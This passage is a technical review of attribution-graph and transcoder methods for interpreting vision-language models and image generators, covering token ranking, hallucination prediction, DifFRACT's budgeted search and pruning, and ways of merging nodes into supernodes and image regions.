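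$$S = \sum_{l}\sum_i f_{l,i}\,\big(d_{l,i}\cdot g_l\big),$$

where $f_{l,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ in layer $l$ at that token, $d_{l,i}$ is the feature's decoder vector, and $g_l$ is the gradient of the word's logit with respect to the MLP's output. A feature with an activation of 8 and a dot product of 0.05 adds 0.4 to the score.

They then removed the top one, five or ten of the 256 image tokens by setting them to zero, using either the transcoders' ranking or one based on sparse autoencoders. They measured the word's probability and the model's uncertainty. In the selected pictures the paper shows, the transcoders' choices looked more relevant to the word than the autoencoders' did, and removing them lowered its probability more. The paper gives no average over the collection and doesn't compare either ranking with tokens chosen at random.

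There is a further reason for caution about the comparison. Adding up $f_{l,i}\,d_{l,i}$ over all the features in a layer gives the network's reconstruction of the MLP output, apart from a constant. The score can therefore be written as

$$S = \sum_l (\hat{y}_l - b_l)\cdot g_l,$$

where $\hat{y}_l$ is the reconstruction and $b_l$ the constant. Damianos and colleagues trained both kinds of network to reproduce the same MLP outputs, and both left about 5% of the variance unexplained. If the score is a plain sum, the two rankings should be nearly the same. Any difference has to come from that 5%, from the constants, or from a step that the paper doesn't describe, such as taking absolute values before adding. The advantage of transcoders in tracing one feature's effect on the next can't account for it, because this score contains no edges between features.

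The removals therefore support the ranking of image tokens, which can be computed with one backward pass and no graph, but they don't test the traced paths.

The control with irrelevant photographs, where removing the highest-ranked tokens changed almost nothing, has a similar weakness. If the model ignores a picture, removing any ten of the picture's tokens should change nothing, however bad the ranking. The graphs for the control questions are better evidence. They contained very few connections between the image and the answer, whereas a method that drew visual paths regardless of the question would have shown more. For captions, the traced paths led to small and plausible regions of the picture. Both observations again rest on examples.

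The paper doesn't report a limit on feature nodes, a pruning threshold or the computing time for its graphs. A missing connection to the image could therefore mean either that the model didn't use the image or that pruning removed weak visual paths.

### How many words share a feature

Damianos and colleagues did measure their features over a large sample, 10,000 examples from Flickr30K. They counted how many different text tokens activated each of the 40,960 features per layer:

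- only 4 features were active for a single token;
- 88% were active for between 2 and 100 tokens;
- 12% were active for between 101 and 2,412;
- 45 features were active for all 2,413 tokens in the sample.

The count doesn't quite support their conclusion that the features are not monosemantic, meaning that a feature usually has more than one meaning. A feature for dogs ought to respond to "dog", "dogs", "puppy" and "terrier", and a feature for clothing to dozens of words. The 45 universal features are more of a problem for reading graphs, since a node that is active for every word can give little information about any particular one.

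Few measurements exist of how many features are active in practice. In the same sample, uncommon tokens activated an average of 49.4 features per layer and common ones 35.4, against a limit of 64. Node counts based on the limit may therefore be too high by a quarter or more, at least for text. The paper gives no equivalent figure for image tokens.

### Predicting hallucinations from a graph's shape

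The third experiment asked whether graphs look different when the model makes something up. Damianos and colleagues used 150 responses from Gemma-3-4B to HaloQuest, a benchmark of questions about images that tend to provoke hallucinations. Labels based on annotations by GPT-5 marked 100 responses as hallucinated and 50 as correct. For each response, they calculated five statistics:

| Statistic | Correct | Hallucinated |
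|---|---|---|
| Nodes along a path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| Layers spanned by a path | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Token positions between the two ends of a path | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature activations (higher when activity is spread over more features) | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the strongest feature in total activation | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The differences in the last three rows were statistically significant but small. Only the first three rows describe paths, since the other two require just a list of active features.

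A logistic regression on the five statistics reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it would score a randomly chosen hallucinated response above a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. A standard approximation for samples of 100 and 50 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.77. The random classifier used for comparison scored 0.55 rather than the expected 0.50, which shows how noisy a test of this size is.

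The distance between token positions had the most weight in the classifier. Damianos and colleagues suggest that hallucinations depend on more local context. They may be right, but the distance also depends on response length, since later words are further from the image. If correct answers were longer on average, the distance would differ between correct and hallucinated answers even if the model used the image in the same way for both. Comparing responses of equal length would help to distinguish these explanations.

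Damianos and colleagues call the result preliminary and don't claim it competes with detectors that use the model's output. But it is the only test in either study of a property of traced paths across many responses.

### Circuits inside a vision encoder

Gemma-3-4B still appears to be the only text-generating vision-language model with published attribution graphs. Mazur and colleagues have since traced image generators. The Gemma graphs leave out the model's vision encoder, but *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) traces two such encoders, OpenCLIP and DINOv2.

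Researchers wanted to know how an encoder recognises an abstract concept in an icon, such as "angry" in a drawing of a face and a fire. They trained transcoders for every layer and traced 1,000 icons in each of three groups, which differed in whether the icon contained the written word. Before tracing, they averaged each feature's activation over all the image patches. This makes the number of nodes independent of image size, but the circuit can't show where in the icon the fire was.

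In CLIP's circuits, features for colours and shapes had the largest share at every depth, but the share of features for objects, text and abstract ideas gradually grew with depth. For icons that consisted mainly of the written word, the circuits took a distinct route, from shape features to text features.

Ding and colleagues also report quantitative results of a kind that the Mars experiment lacks. They ranked paths by the contribution flowing through them and added noise to the features along the strongest ones. Strong noise on features carrying half of the flow reduced the probability of the right concept by a factor of about seven. In a matched control, noise on random features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller.

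They avoided manual labelling by having GPT-5-nano list what was visible in each icon and matching features to those lists. The automatic classification of concepts as colour or shape, object, text or abstract idea matched the majority vote of human annotators 84.6% of the time. But the procedure can label a feature only with something present in the icon, so it could not have found the space shuttle feature in the photograph of Mars.

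Their transcoders are also much less sparse than those for Gemma. They keep 1,024 active features for vectors of 768 numbers, while Yang and colleagues kept 48 features for vectors of 2,560. This difference and the simple icons make it hard to say how well the method would work on a photograph in Gemma's encoder.

### Where the cost falls

Training the transcoders takes most of the GPU time for a single graph of Gemma-3-4B. Yang and colleagues used 480 GPU hours for training, 20 for finding examples for the features and a third of an hour for the graph itself. The transcoders are trained only once per model, but finding examples would also take 480 GPU hours over 24 graphs, unless many of the same features recurred.

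A researcher may be able to avoid training transcoders by using Google's from the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*. Yang and colleagues found that training data affects reconstruction, so anyone who reuses these transcoders should first measure their reconstruction errors at image positions.

It is harder to avoid having people read the features. If an expert needed two minutes per feature, 1,000 features would take 33 hours, before any grouping or drawing. This reading time, more than the price of GPUs, seems to explain why Yang and colleagues present a few circuits and no statistics. Damianos and colleagues could compare 150 responses because their five statistics require no labels. At 20 minutes each, 150 graphs would take about 50 GPU hours, roughly what Yang and colleagues would use on examples for two and a half graphs.

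Automatic labelling would help, but Yang and colleagues found that existing methods require too much computation for image features. For text models, *ADAG* groups a graph's features by their attribution patterns and generates a description of each group. This approach would at least leave fewer items to read.

Until something similar works for images, the reader's time also limits how much of a photograph a graph can include. Keeping another 1,000 features after pruning adds about 20 GPU hours of labelling at the rate Yang and colleagues report, and perhaps another week of an expert's work, even if the search has already explored those features.

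## June 2026: a fixed computing budget and separate thresholds for image and text

Mazur and colleagues' method, DifFRACT, stops after 1,000 backward passes per graph. Yang and colleagues ran far more for Gemma-3-4B, with a cap of 7,500 features per graph, although they had fewer token positions to trace. DifFRACT also prunes image nodes and text nodes separately so that one kind doesn't crowd out the other.

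The traced model, FLUX.1[schnell], generates images from written prompts. Its graphs can show how the word "red" in a prompt contributes to a red region of the image. Researchers studying a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, usually want to know how a region of the image contributes to a word in the output.

The search and the pruning rules should still carry over, because they require only a weighted graph with separate image and text nodes. That separation is cleaner in the 16 blocks of FLUX.1 that DifFRACT traces. Each MLP there processes either the 1,024 image positions or the 512 text positions, so every traced feature belongs to one stream. The graphs omit the model's last 38 blocks, which process the two streams together. Gemma-3-4B uses the same MLPs for image and text in every layer, so a researcher would have to sort nodes by position instead. Some "text"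 nodes would then carry information from the photograph, because question tokens often absorb it.

### One feature as the target

The target of a DifFRACT graph might be a "cat eyes" feature in layer 12, at a patch where the cat's face is taking shape, during one of the model's four denoising steps. The method traces the feature's input before the threshold, so it also works for inactive targets, and a researcher could ask why a feature for red stayed off.

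Mazur and colleagues trained and publicly released 32 transcoders, one each for the image and text streams in layers 0 to 15, with 49,152 features per transcoder. Training six of them took about ten hours on one H100, so the whole set would take roughly 53 GPU hours. Each transcoder also receives the denoising step as an input. Without it, the text transcoders they tested had about twice the error or needed several times as many active features, while the image transcoders hardly changed.

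The edges come from the same kind of linear model that Ameisen and colleagues built, with attention patterns and normalisation held fixed. FLUX.1 multiplies each MLP's output by a gate, a vector that depends on the denoising step and the prompt. The gate is constant within a graph, so it becomes another factor in the edge weight.

The full graph would be very large. An average of 82 to 605 features are active at each image position and 23 to 394 at each text position, depending on the layer. Even at the lowest averages, the 15 layers below a target in layer 15 contain 15 × (1,024 × 82 + 512 × 23), or about 1.4 million, feature nodes. Many of these nodes are unrelated to the words of the prompt because the software pads every prompt to 512 tokens.

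### Spending 1,000 backward passes

The search works backwards from the target:

1. Run one backward pass to find all of the target's incoming edges. Keep those with an absolute weight of at least 0.001.
2. Score every feature found so far whose own incoming edges are still unknown.
3. Run a backward pass for each of the 50 features with the highest scores, and add the sources it finds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the 1,000 passes run out.
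5. Fold the features that remain unexplored into truncation-error nodes.

The score of an unexplored feature $v$ is

$$\sigma(v) = \sum_{u} |A_{v \to u}| \times \text{reach}(u),$$

where $u$ runs over the explored features that $v$ feeds. The reach of $u$ is the summed strength of its paths to the target through the explored part of the graph, with weights normalised as in Anthropic's pruning. The target itself has a reach of 1.

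Suppose the target's only sources are p and q, with weights of 6 and 2. After the search has explored both, p has a reach of 0.75 and q has a reach of 0.25. The search has also found that r adds 4 to p and s adds 8 to q. r scores 4 × 0.75 = 3 and s scores 8 × 0.25 = 2, so the search explores r before s, even though r's edge has half the weight of s's.

Unlike Anthropic's ranking, the score uses the raw weight of the last edge. If s added 16 to q instead of 8, it would score 4 and overtake r. Anthropic's measure would divide that edge by q's total input, so if r and s were the only inputs to p and q, r would have an influence of 0.75 and s 0.25, whatever the edge weights. The search can therefore use passes on features with large weights that the later pruning step ranks low because it normalises every edge.

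The target uses one pass, and the remaining 999 passes are spread over 20 rounds. The search updates its ranking after every 50 features, so it can soon pick up features that act through several others.

The median graph took 40 minutes on one H100 (range 30 to 60), including an ablation test that Mazur and colleagues ran on each graph. The median works out to at most 2.4 seconds per pass. At that speed, exploring all 1.4 million features would take about 40 days. The Gemma graphs took half as long even though their cap was 7.5 times higher, perhaps because circuit-tracer can handle many targets in one batched pass, while the published DifFRACT algorithm handles the 50 chosen features one at a time.

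### Two kinds of error node

When the search stops, it has traced the effects of many features but not their causes. If these features stayed in the graph as ordinary nodes without incoming edges, a reader could mistake them for the start of a path. DifFRACT therefore combines all the unexplored features at the same layer, stream and position into a single truncation-error node. If three such features add 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 to a later feature, the edge from the truncation-error node to that feature has a weight of 0.6. DifFRACT drops the edge if the absolute value of its weight is below 0.001.

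The ordinary error nodes of an attribution graph represent reconstruction errors, which more searching cannot break down into features. Truncation errors consist of features that the transcoder identified, and more backward passes would restore these as nodes with their own inputs. If most of a target's input comes from truncation errors, the budget was too small, but if most comes from reconstruction errors, the transcoders need improving.

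A truncation-error node records where the missing features were, but not which ones. A reader would see that something at an image position in layer 7 mattered, but would have to check the stored edges to learn whether it was a feature for fur or for shadows. Mazur and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately, but their summary of what the pruned graphs account for combines them, so it doesn't show whether the graphs for image features are limited more by the budget or by the transcoders.

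### What a larger budget adds

To choose the budget, Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 30 targets with 500 passes and again with 1,500. For each graph, they compared one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model.

| Backward passes | Rank correlation with real ablations | Nodes after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.658 | 317 |
| 1,500 | 0.691 | 652 |

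Tripling the budget raised the correlation by 0.033 and doubled the number of nodes someone would have to read. Mazur and colleagues concluded that the returns "saturate quickly" and chose a budget of 1,000, which falls between the two they compared but was not itself part of this comparison. Two budgets are too few to show where the returns level off, although the gain from the extra passes was clearly small on this measure.

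The measure also favours small budgets because it covers only the 30 most influential features in each graph. A search that explores the most influential features first has probably found most of those 30 within 500 passes. The additional 1,000 passes mostly add weaker features, which hardly affect the measure. The result supports a small budget for finding a target's main causes, but it is little evidence that the weaker causes don't matter.

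### One threshold or two

In circuit-tracer, Hanna and colleagues apply one node threshold and one edge threshold to the whole graph. Mazur and colleagues object that this can remove everything one stream, image or text, contributes at several layers. In their graphs, text features are concentrated in the early layers, and image features dominate the deep ones. If one stream has much less influence overall, its nodes fall to the bottom of a joint ranking and are pruned first.

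Consider a graph with three image nodes, whose influences are 50, 25 and 15, and three text nodes, whose influences are 6, 3 and 1. A joint threshold of 80% keeps all three image nodes, because the first two cover only 75% of the total influence, and removes all the text nodes. Separate thresholds of 80% keep the top two nodes of each type, which cover 83% of the image influence and 90% of the text influence.

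DifFRACT uses the usual thresholds, 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, but applies them to each stream separately. An edge counts towards the threshold for its source node's stream. DifFRACT ranks each stream's input node together with that stream's features, and always keeps both kinds of error node so that the pruned graph still shows how much it leaves unexplained.

Mazur and colleagues computed graphs for 20 image features at all four denoising steps and summed the absolute edge weights. Text sources supplied 89.9% of the total at the first step, when the image is still noise, and 5.4% at the last. A joint threshold for image and text would therefore tend to delete the image side of early graphs and the text side of late ones. In an intervention that confirmed the shift, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing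 them during the last two steps never removed it.

That second result also shows a weakness of separate thresholds. A graph at the last step keeps 80% of the text stream's influence, however small that influence is, so it contains text nodes even though suppressing text features so late had no visible effect on the cat. The same could happen in a vision-language model. When Damianos and colleagues asked "What is 20 + 30?" next to an irrelevant photograph, their graphs contained very few connections to the image. If the image had its own 80% threshold, the graph would always keep some image nodes, and a reader might conclude that the photograph had helped. Reporting each stream's share of the total influence next to the graph would prevent that mistake.

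Researchers who discard tokens to make multimodal models faster have faced a similar problem. *Allocation Before Ranking* (2026) reports that when audio and video tokens are ranked together, audio can take up a disproportionate share of the tokens kept. Its method first sets how many tokens to keep from each modality, then ranks tokens within each modality and reassigns any unused allocation. DifFRACT guarantees each stream a share of influence rather than a number of nodes, so one stream can still fill most of the graph.

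The case for separate thresholds rests on this reasoning. Mazur and colleagues don't report pruning the same graphs with a joint threshold, so it isn't known how often whole regions would have disappeared or whether the graphs would have predicted ablations less accurately.

### How large the graphs are

Mazur and colleagues measured the size of 86 graphs, 51 with an image feature as the target and 35 with a text feature. They merged each feature's copies at different positions into one node after the search and before the pruning. The table gives medians.

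| Stage | Nodes, image targets | Edges, image targets | Nodes, text targets | Edges, text targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

The search explores at most 1,000 features, so more than 9,000 of the 10,356 nodes in a typical image graph must be error or input nodes, each at a single position. Merging these nodes leaves one error node of each kind per layer and stream, or at most 60 for a target in layer 15.

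Pruning typically leaves only a tenth of the nodes in Anthropic's graphs, but here it leaves about a third for image targets and half for text targets. More nodes remain because the computing budget has already excluded most of the weak features that pruning would otherwise remove, not because these graphs are more complete.

Graphs for text targets start with fewer than half as many nodes as graphs for image targets but are larger after pruning. Mazur and colleagues attribute this to influence being concentrated in a few features in the image stream and spread more evenly in the text stream, so it takes more text nodes to reach 80% of the total. For example, if five nodes have influences of 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5, the top two reach the threshold, but if each has an influence of 20, it takes four.

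The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't publish the distributions of influence behind it. The closest measurement it reports is slightly at odds with the explanation. Among the features that survived pruning, edge weights were a little more unequal in the text stream (Gini coefficient 0.52, where 0 means perfectly equal) than in the image stream (0.49). This doesn't contradict the explanation, because edge weights and influence are different quantities.

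Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs for their case studies. Even 310 nodes were too many to read, so they looked at 50 to 100 in each graph.

### Ablating features in the original model

The sum of a target's incoming edges can be correct even if the graph misdescribes how FLUX.1 works. Mazur and colleagues therefore tested all 86 graphs against the original model:

1. Take the graph as it stands after the search and the folding of unexplored features, before merging and pruning.
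2. Choose the 30 feature nodes with the most total influence on other features.
3. Remove one of them from the original model by subtracting its activation times its decoder vector from the MLP's output, only at that node's position.
4. Run the model and record how much the input to each of the other 29 features changes.
5. Repeat for all 30, and compare the changes with the influences in the graph.

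This gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs per graph. A feature can't affect another in the same layer or an earlier one, so at least half of the pairs have no effect, predicted or real. The test leaves these out, and at most 435 pairs remain.

The comparison uses correlations because the two quantities have different units. An influence is a sum of shares, while the measured change is in units of a feature's input. The test also ignores signs, so it can't detect when the graph shows one feature supporting another that it actually suppresses.

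| | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, mean | 0.676 | 0.545 |
| Rank correlation, median | 0.693 | 0.563 |
| Rank correlation, range | 0.346 to 0.895 | 0.323 to 0.730 |
| Linear correlation, mean | 0.769 | 0.744 |
| Linear correlation, median | 0.778 | 0.764 |

The figure for image targets is close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found for a text model in a related test. The experiments differ, so the comparison shows only that tracing isn't obviously less reliable for an image generator than for a text model.

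The linear correlations are higher than the rank correlations because a few very strong links dominate them, and the graphs predict those links well. A rank correlation gives every pair equal weight. Among pairs with low or medium predicted influence, real effects could differ tenfold or more even when the predictions were nearly the same. This scatter was wider for text targets, which explains their lower rank correlation. It is a problem for pruning because the graph is least accurate at ordering the nodes and edges near the cut-off.

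The 86 targets came from the case studies, so they aren't a random sample of features. Mazur and colleagues kept a graph when it suggested a hypothesis they could test, which may have favoured graphs that made sense. They did not choose the pairs within each graph by hand. The test comes before pruning, so it doesn't measure the faithfulness of the 310-node graphs that people read.

Mazur and colleagues repeated the test on two other image generators with new transcoders and the same search settings. On 80 graphs for each model, all with image targets, the median rank correlation was 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 for SD3.5-medium. Over the denoising steps, it rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for FLUX.1[dev] and fell from 0.68 to 0.50 for SD3.5-medium. They had not retuned any settings for SD3.5-medium. Its feature activations are about ten times weaker than those of the FLUX models, so the weight limit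 of 0.001 was in effect much stricter for it.

### Do the graphs find better features than simpler methods?

FLUX.1 often draws a stop sign in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues tried to correct this on eight such prompts, with 30 images per prompt, by suppressing an image feature for red together with three text features. They chose the text features either from the red feature's graph or by how often they were active together with the red feature across 48 prompts (co-activation).

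| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage in producing the right colour was not statistically significant. One annotator, who didn't know which method had produced each image, found that the graph destroyed fewer objects, by 7.9 points. When a vision-language model judged the same images, the difference fell to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

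The graph's advantage over co-activation was clearer on FLUX.1[dev], where the vision-language model was the only judge. Among images that were red without intervention, features from the graph produced the requested colour in 81.9% and destroyed the object in 7.2%. Features chosen by co-activation produced the requested colour in 62.7% and destroyed the object in 31.3%. On FLUX.1[schnell], co-activation comes close to the graph's success rate with a small fraction of the computation, since it needs no backward passes.

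## Grouping image patches into regions, objects and shared features

Most of the reduction in DifFRACT's graphs comes from merging nodes before pruning, which takes a typical image graph from 10,356 nodes to 900. Merging replaces several nodes with one and adds up their edges, so the graph keeps their combined contribution and loses only the distinctions between them, whereas pruning deletes a node together with its contribution.

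Merging patches before pruning matters for photographs because the evidence in an image is often spread thinly across many patches. Suppose 40 patches of fur each add 0.1 to a "sea otter" feature, while one word in the prompt adds 1. Deleting every edge below 0.5 would leave only the word. Merging the 40 patches first gives the fur a single edge of 4, which is four times the word's contribution.

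The table compares four ways to merge nodes, using the otter photograph in Gemma-3-4B with 48 active features at every layer and position.

| What becomes one node | Feature nodes left | What the graph still shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same feature at every position | 1,632 to 417,792 | Which features took part | Where in the photograph they acted |
| Everything in a block of 4 by 4 neighbouring image tokens, layer by layer | 544 | Which part of the photograph mattered | What the model found there |
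| Everything under an object's mask, layer by layer | 102 | Which object mattered | Which property of the object mattered |
| Features with similar meanings | As few as the reader chooses | The main steps towards the answer | Differences between the features in a group |

The first row has a wide range because the reduction in nodes depends on how many features the positions share. If all 256 positions activated the same 48 features in each layer, 1,632 nodes would remain. If no two positions shared a feature, merging would remove no nodes. The third row assumes three groups: the otter, the water, and the tokens that contain some of each.

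### Adding up a feature's copies

DifFRACT uses the first method, position aggregation. If feature $i$ has an edge to the target $t$ from each position $p$ where it is active, the merged edge is

$$\bar{A}_{i \to t} = \sum_p A_{(i,p) \to t}.$$

Merging only regroups the terms of a sum, so it doesn't change the target's total input. Mazur and colleagues report that it reduces the average number of nodes by a factor of about 12 for image targets and about 6 for text targets.

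Very little of that reduction comes from features, since most of the merged nodes are error or input nodes. A typical image graph must still contain at least 837 different features after merging, so merging removed at most about 160 of the 999 feature nodes that the search can explore.

A merged edge may therefore represent only a small part of a feature's effect. Suppose a "fur" feature is active at 200 patches and the search explores two of them. The merged edge adds up the contributions from those two patches. The contributions from the other 198 go into a truncation-error node, mixed with those of unrelated features. The graph's total is still correct, but the effect attributed to the fur feature is much too low.

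Mazur and colleagues also keep a map of how strongly each merged feature is active at every position. The pruning algorithm does not use these maps, but they help people read the graph. One example has a graph for the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right" and another for a prompt with the two objects swapped. Both graphs explain the same image feature, which responds to red regions.

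The first graph contained three text features for "left" and none for "right", and the second contained the reverse. Both prompts contained both words, so the merged nodes alone don't explain the difference. The maps show that the "left" features were active on the phrase "red house on the left", and the "right" features on "red house on the right". Each graph therefore included the location of the red object.

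An intervention supported this reading. Amplifying the "right" features and suppressing the "left" ones moved the red object to the right half in 85% of images. Suppressing the "left" features alone, at the same strength, moved it in 39%. Mazur and colleagues changed each feature at all positions at once, which is the appropriate test for a merged node.

These maps cover the prompt's words rather than image patches. Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable location features in the image stream. If vision-language models also lack such features, a map over the image tokens may be the only record of where in the image the evidence was.

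### When contributions cancel

Suppose a feature adds 0.3 to the target at ten positions and subtracts 0.3 at nine others. The merged edge is

$$10 \times 0.3 - 9 \times 0.3 = 0.3,$$

although the absolute contributions add up to 19 × 0.3 = 5.7. The same feature can have opposite effects at different positions because an edge depends on the attention heads that carry the information as well as on the feature. One head may turn fur on the animal's face into evidence for an otter, while another turns fur at the edge of the picture into evidence against it.

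In the linear model behind the graph, removing the feature from every position lowers the target's input by 0.3, which matches the merged edge. But the merged edge does not show that removing the feature from only the first ten positions would lower the input by 3, or that removing it from only the other nine would raise it by 2.7.

Cancellation also distorts comparisons between features. A second feature with a single edge of 0.6 now looks twice as important as the first, although its absolute contribution is only about a tenth as large. Any pruning after merging uses this distorted ranking.

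In the example, the activation map would show 19 active positions, but not which ones helped and which ones hurt. A map of edge weights would show that, and the backward pass has already computed the weights. The graph could also show the absolute total for every merged edge. Here the signed total is only 5% of the absolute total, so a reader would know to look at the separate positions.

Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that cancellation can hide structure but write that it doesn't appear to be the limiting factor for the targets they studied. Their evidence, that the merged nodes are easy to interpret with the maps, is weak because a node can be easy to interpret even when its edge has nearly cancelled out. Counting how many merged edges are much smaller than their absolute totals would be more convincing.

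### Merging after the search

If the feature had added 0.3 at ten positions and subtracted 0.3 at ten others, its merged edge would be zero, and a search that merged positions first would miss the feature. Mazur and colleagues therefore explore the graph position by position and merge only afterwards.

The drawback is that every copy of a feature needs its own backward pass. The search order also ranks evidence spread over many patches too low. A feature with 100 edges of 0.05 into a node contributes 5 in total, but the search ranks each copy separately, so it places all 100 after a single edge of 0.3 into the same node. Large areas of fur or water could easily produce this pattern.

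A compromise would be to rank each feature by the sum of its absolute contributions over all positions, then explore its strongest copies. Positive and negative contributions would no longer cancel out, and many weak copies would add up. The remaining copies would still go into truncation-error nodes.

### Supernodes made by hand

Position aggregation never combines two different features, even if they are near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues combined such features by hand for Gemma-3-4B. They grouped features into a supernode if they represented similar concepts or had similar effects on the model's behaviour, then summed the edges between supernodes. For example, if three near-duplicate "wet fur" features each have an edge of 0.2 to each of two "sea otter" features, the six edges become a single edge of 1.2.

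Some features could reasonably go into more than one group. In the late layers, Yang and colleagues found features that respond similarly to sea otters, seals and beavers, which belong together by appearance but not by species. The photograph of the six-fingered hand is a harder case, because one feature represented both the look of a hand and the number five. The choice of group doesn't change the graph's edges, but it does change how the graph is interpreted. If an annotator puts the feature with the number features, the model seems to have counted the fingers, whereas if it goes with the hand features, the model seems to have relied on an association between hands and five fingers.

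Interventions can show whether the features in a group do the same thing. In FLUX.1, Mazur and colleagues found two features for reflections, in layers 11 and 12, that were active in similar places, so an annotator would probably merge them. When suppressing the layer 11 feature made the reflection fade or vanish, the surface of the water or mirror stayed intact in 86.4% of images, compared with only 37.5% for the layer 12 feature. A single annotator made these judgements. The layer 11 feature was also by far the strongest source of the layer 12 feature, so merging them would hide the most important edge in the graph inside a node.

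Features with related meanings can differ even more. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues compared five features active on the words "baseball bat" with five active on related words, such as "batter" and "glove". When they suppressed the related set, human judges found a bat-shaped object with nothing to identify it as a bat in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% for the first set. When a vision-language model judged the images, the figure for the related set fell to 37.5%, which was still higher than the figure for the first set. Grouping all ten features into a single "baseball" supernode would have hidden any difference between the two sets.

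Supernodes that span several layers can also create loops in the graph. For example, a fur feature in layer 5 may feed an otter feature in layer 10, which feeds another fur feature in layer 15. Grouping the two fur features creates a loop between fur and otter, so paths can go round indefinitely, whereas the number of layers limited path length in the original graph. It is safer to compute influence before grouping, or to keep a separate supernode for each layer.

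### Supernodes made automatically

Grouping by hand is slow even for text. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a graph for one short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features, and an experienced person needs about two hours to read it. The paper proposes a way to group features by how they respond to new prompts:

1. Compute the attribution graph for the original prompt.
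2. Have a language model write probe prompts, each about a particular concept but with the same sentence structure as the original.
3. Record how each feature in the graph responds to the probes. Fixed rules then sort the features into supernodes according to these responses.
4. Test the supernodes by swapping the features for one entity with those for another. As a control, make the same change to random features from outside the relevant supernodes, with the same number of features in each layer.

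For example, a feature for Texas should activate on several probes about Texas but not on probes that mention another state. Two features that pass this test can go into the same group even if the examples that activate them most look different.

The ICML 2026 version reports 45,596 swaps across four areas of factual knowledge. The supernodes had the predicted effect "in every one of them", which seems to mean in each of the four areas rather than in each swap. This strongly supports the labels but doesn't show how often an individual swap succeeds. All the tests used text prompts.

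Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They give a language model written descriptions of the features and ask it to group them into supernodes. On automated measures, these supernodes were as interpretable as those made by people. For 97 of 100 questions that required an intermediate step to name a capital city, the method recovered a supernode for that step. Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out those worth a person's attention.

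A feature's description summarises what it responds to in general, while a probe tests the distinction that matters for the current prompt. For images, descriptions would be the harder of the two to obtain, because Yang and colleagues found that existing automatic methods need too much computation for image features.

Probe images look more practical. A researcher could collect pictures of an otter in water, an otter on sand, a seal in water and water with no animal, then group the features by which pictures activate them. An "otter" feature should respond to the first two, and a "water" feature to all except the second. The 30 extra sea otter pictures that Yang and colleagues used can't separate features of the animal from features of its usual surroundings, so a probe set would need the other combinations too.

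### From patches to regions and objects

Yang and colleagues grouped features by function, and Mazur and colleagues merged them across positions. Neither method produces a separate node for the otter or the water. The closest precedent is the attention-knockout study by Zhang and colleagues, which divided the image into object tokens and other tokens. Their graph had no features, but the same division could work in an attribution graph.

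The simplest version divides the image into equal blocks. A block of 4 by 4 tokens in Gemma 3 covers 224 by 224 pixels, and 16 blocks cover the picture. This needs no extra software, but a block boundary may run straight through the otter's face. An object mask, drawn by a person or a segmentation program, follows the outline instead. The rest of the procedure would be the same:

1. Resize the mask in the same way as the photograph, then calculate how much of each image token's square every object covers.
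2. Assign the nodes at each token to a group $G$, such as the otter or the water.
3. For every pair of groups, add up the edges with their signs, and separately without them:

$$S_{G \to H} = \sum_{s \in G}\sum_{t \in H} A_{s \to t}, \qquad T_{G \to H} = \sum_{s \in G}\sum_{t \in H} |A_{s \to t}|.$$

4. Ablate the whole group in the original model and compare the change with the signed total. Repeat the test on a control region with the same number of tokens.

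Suppose the target is a "sea otter" feature at the last text position, and the sums come out as follows:

| Group | Image tokens | Signed total | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 60 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Water | 180 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Tokens with both | 16 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Based on the signed totals, removing the otter's direct contributions would lower the feature's input by 3.0, while removing the water's would barely change it. The absolute totals show that the water contains strong effects in both directions, so the next step would be to split it into smaller regions. The water's absolute total is the largest partly because the water has three times as many tokens as the otter. Its average per token is less than half the otter's.

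An ablation also changes attention and later features. To test the direct edges fairly, the researcher would hold both fixed, then let them change to measure the full effect. Painting the otter out of the photograph would test a broader effect, because the vision encoder would then process a different picture.

Grouping the targets can also save computation. The frozen model is linear, so a single backward pass can start from all the features in $H$ and return their combined incoming edges. With three groups in each of 34 layers, 102 passes would give all the signed totals between image groups, instead of one pass for each of up to 417,792 features. This method can't compute the absolute totals, which would reveal any cancellation, because positive and negative effects on different targets cancel during the pass. The sum also treats every target as equally important, so it would be sensible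 to weight each one by its effect on the answer.

### Boundaries and overlapping objects

Image tokens are large compared with many objects. A square object 224 pixels wide whose edges fall halfway through tokens touches 25 tokens but fills only nine, so the other 16 also contain something else. An object twice as wide, aligned the same way, touches 81 tokens and only partly fills 32 of them. An object 40 pixels wide never fills a token.

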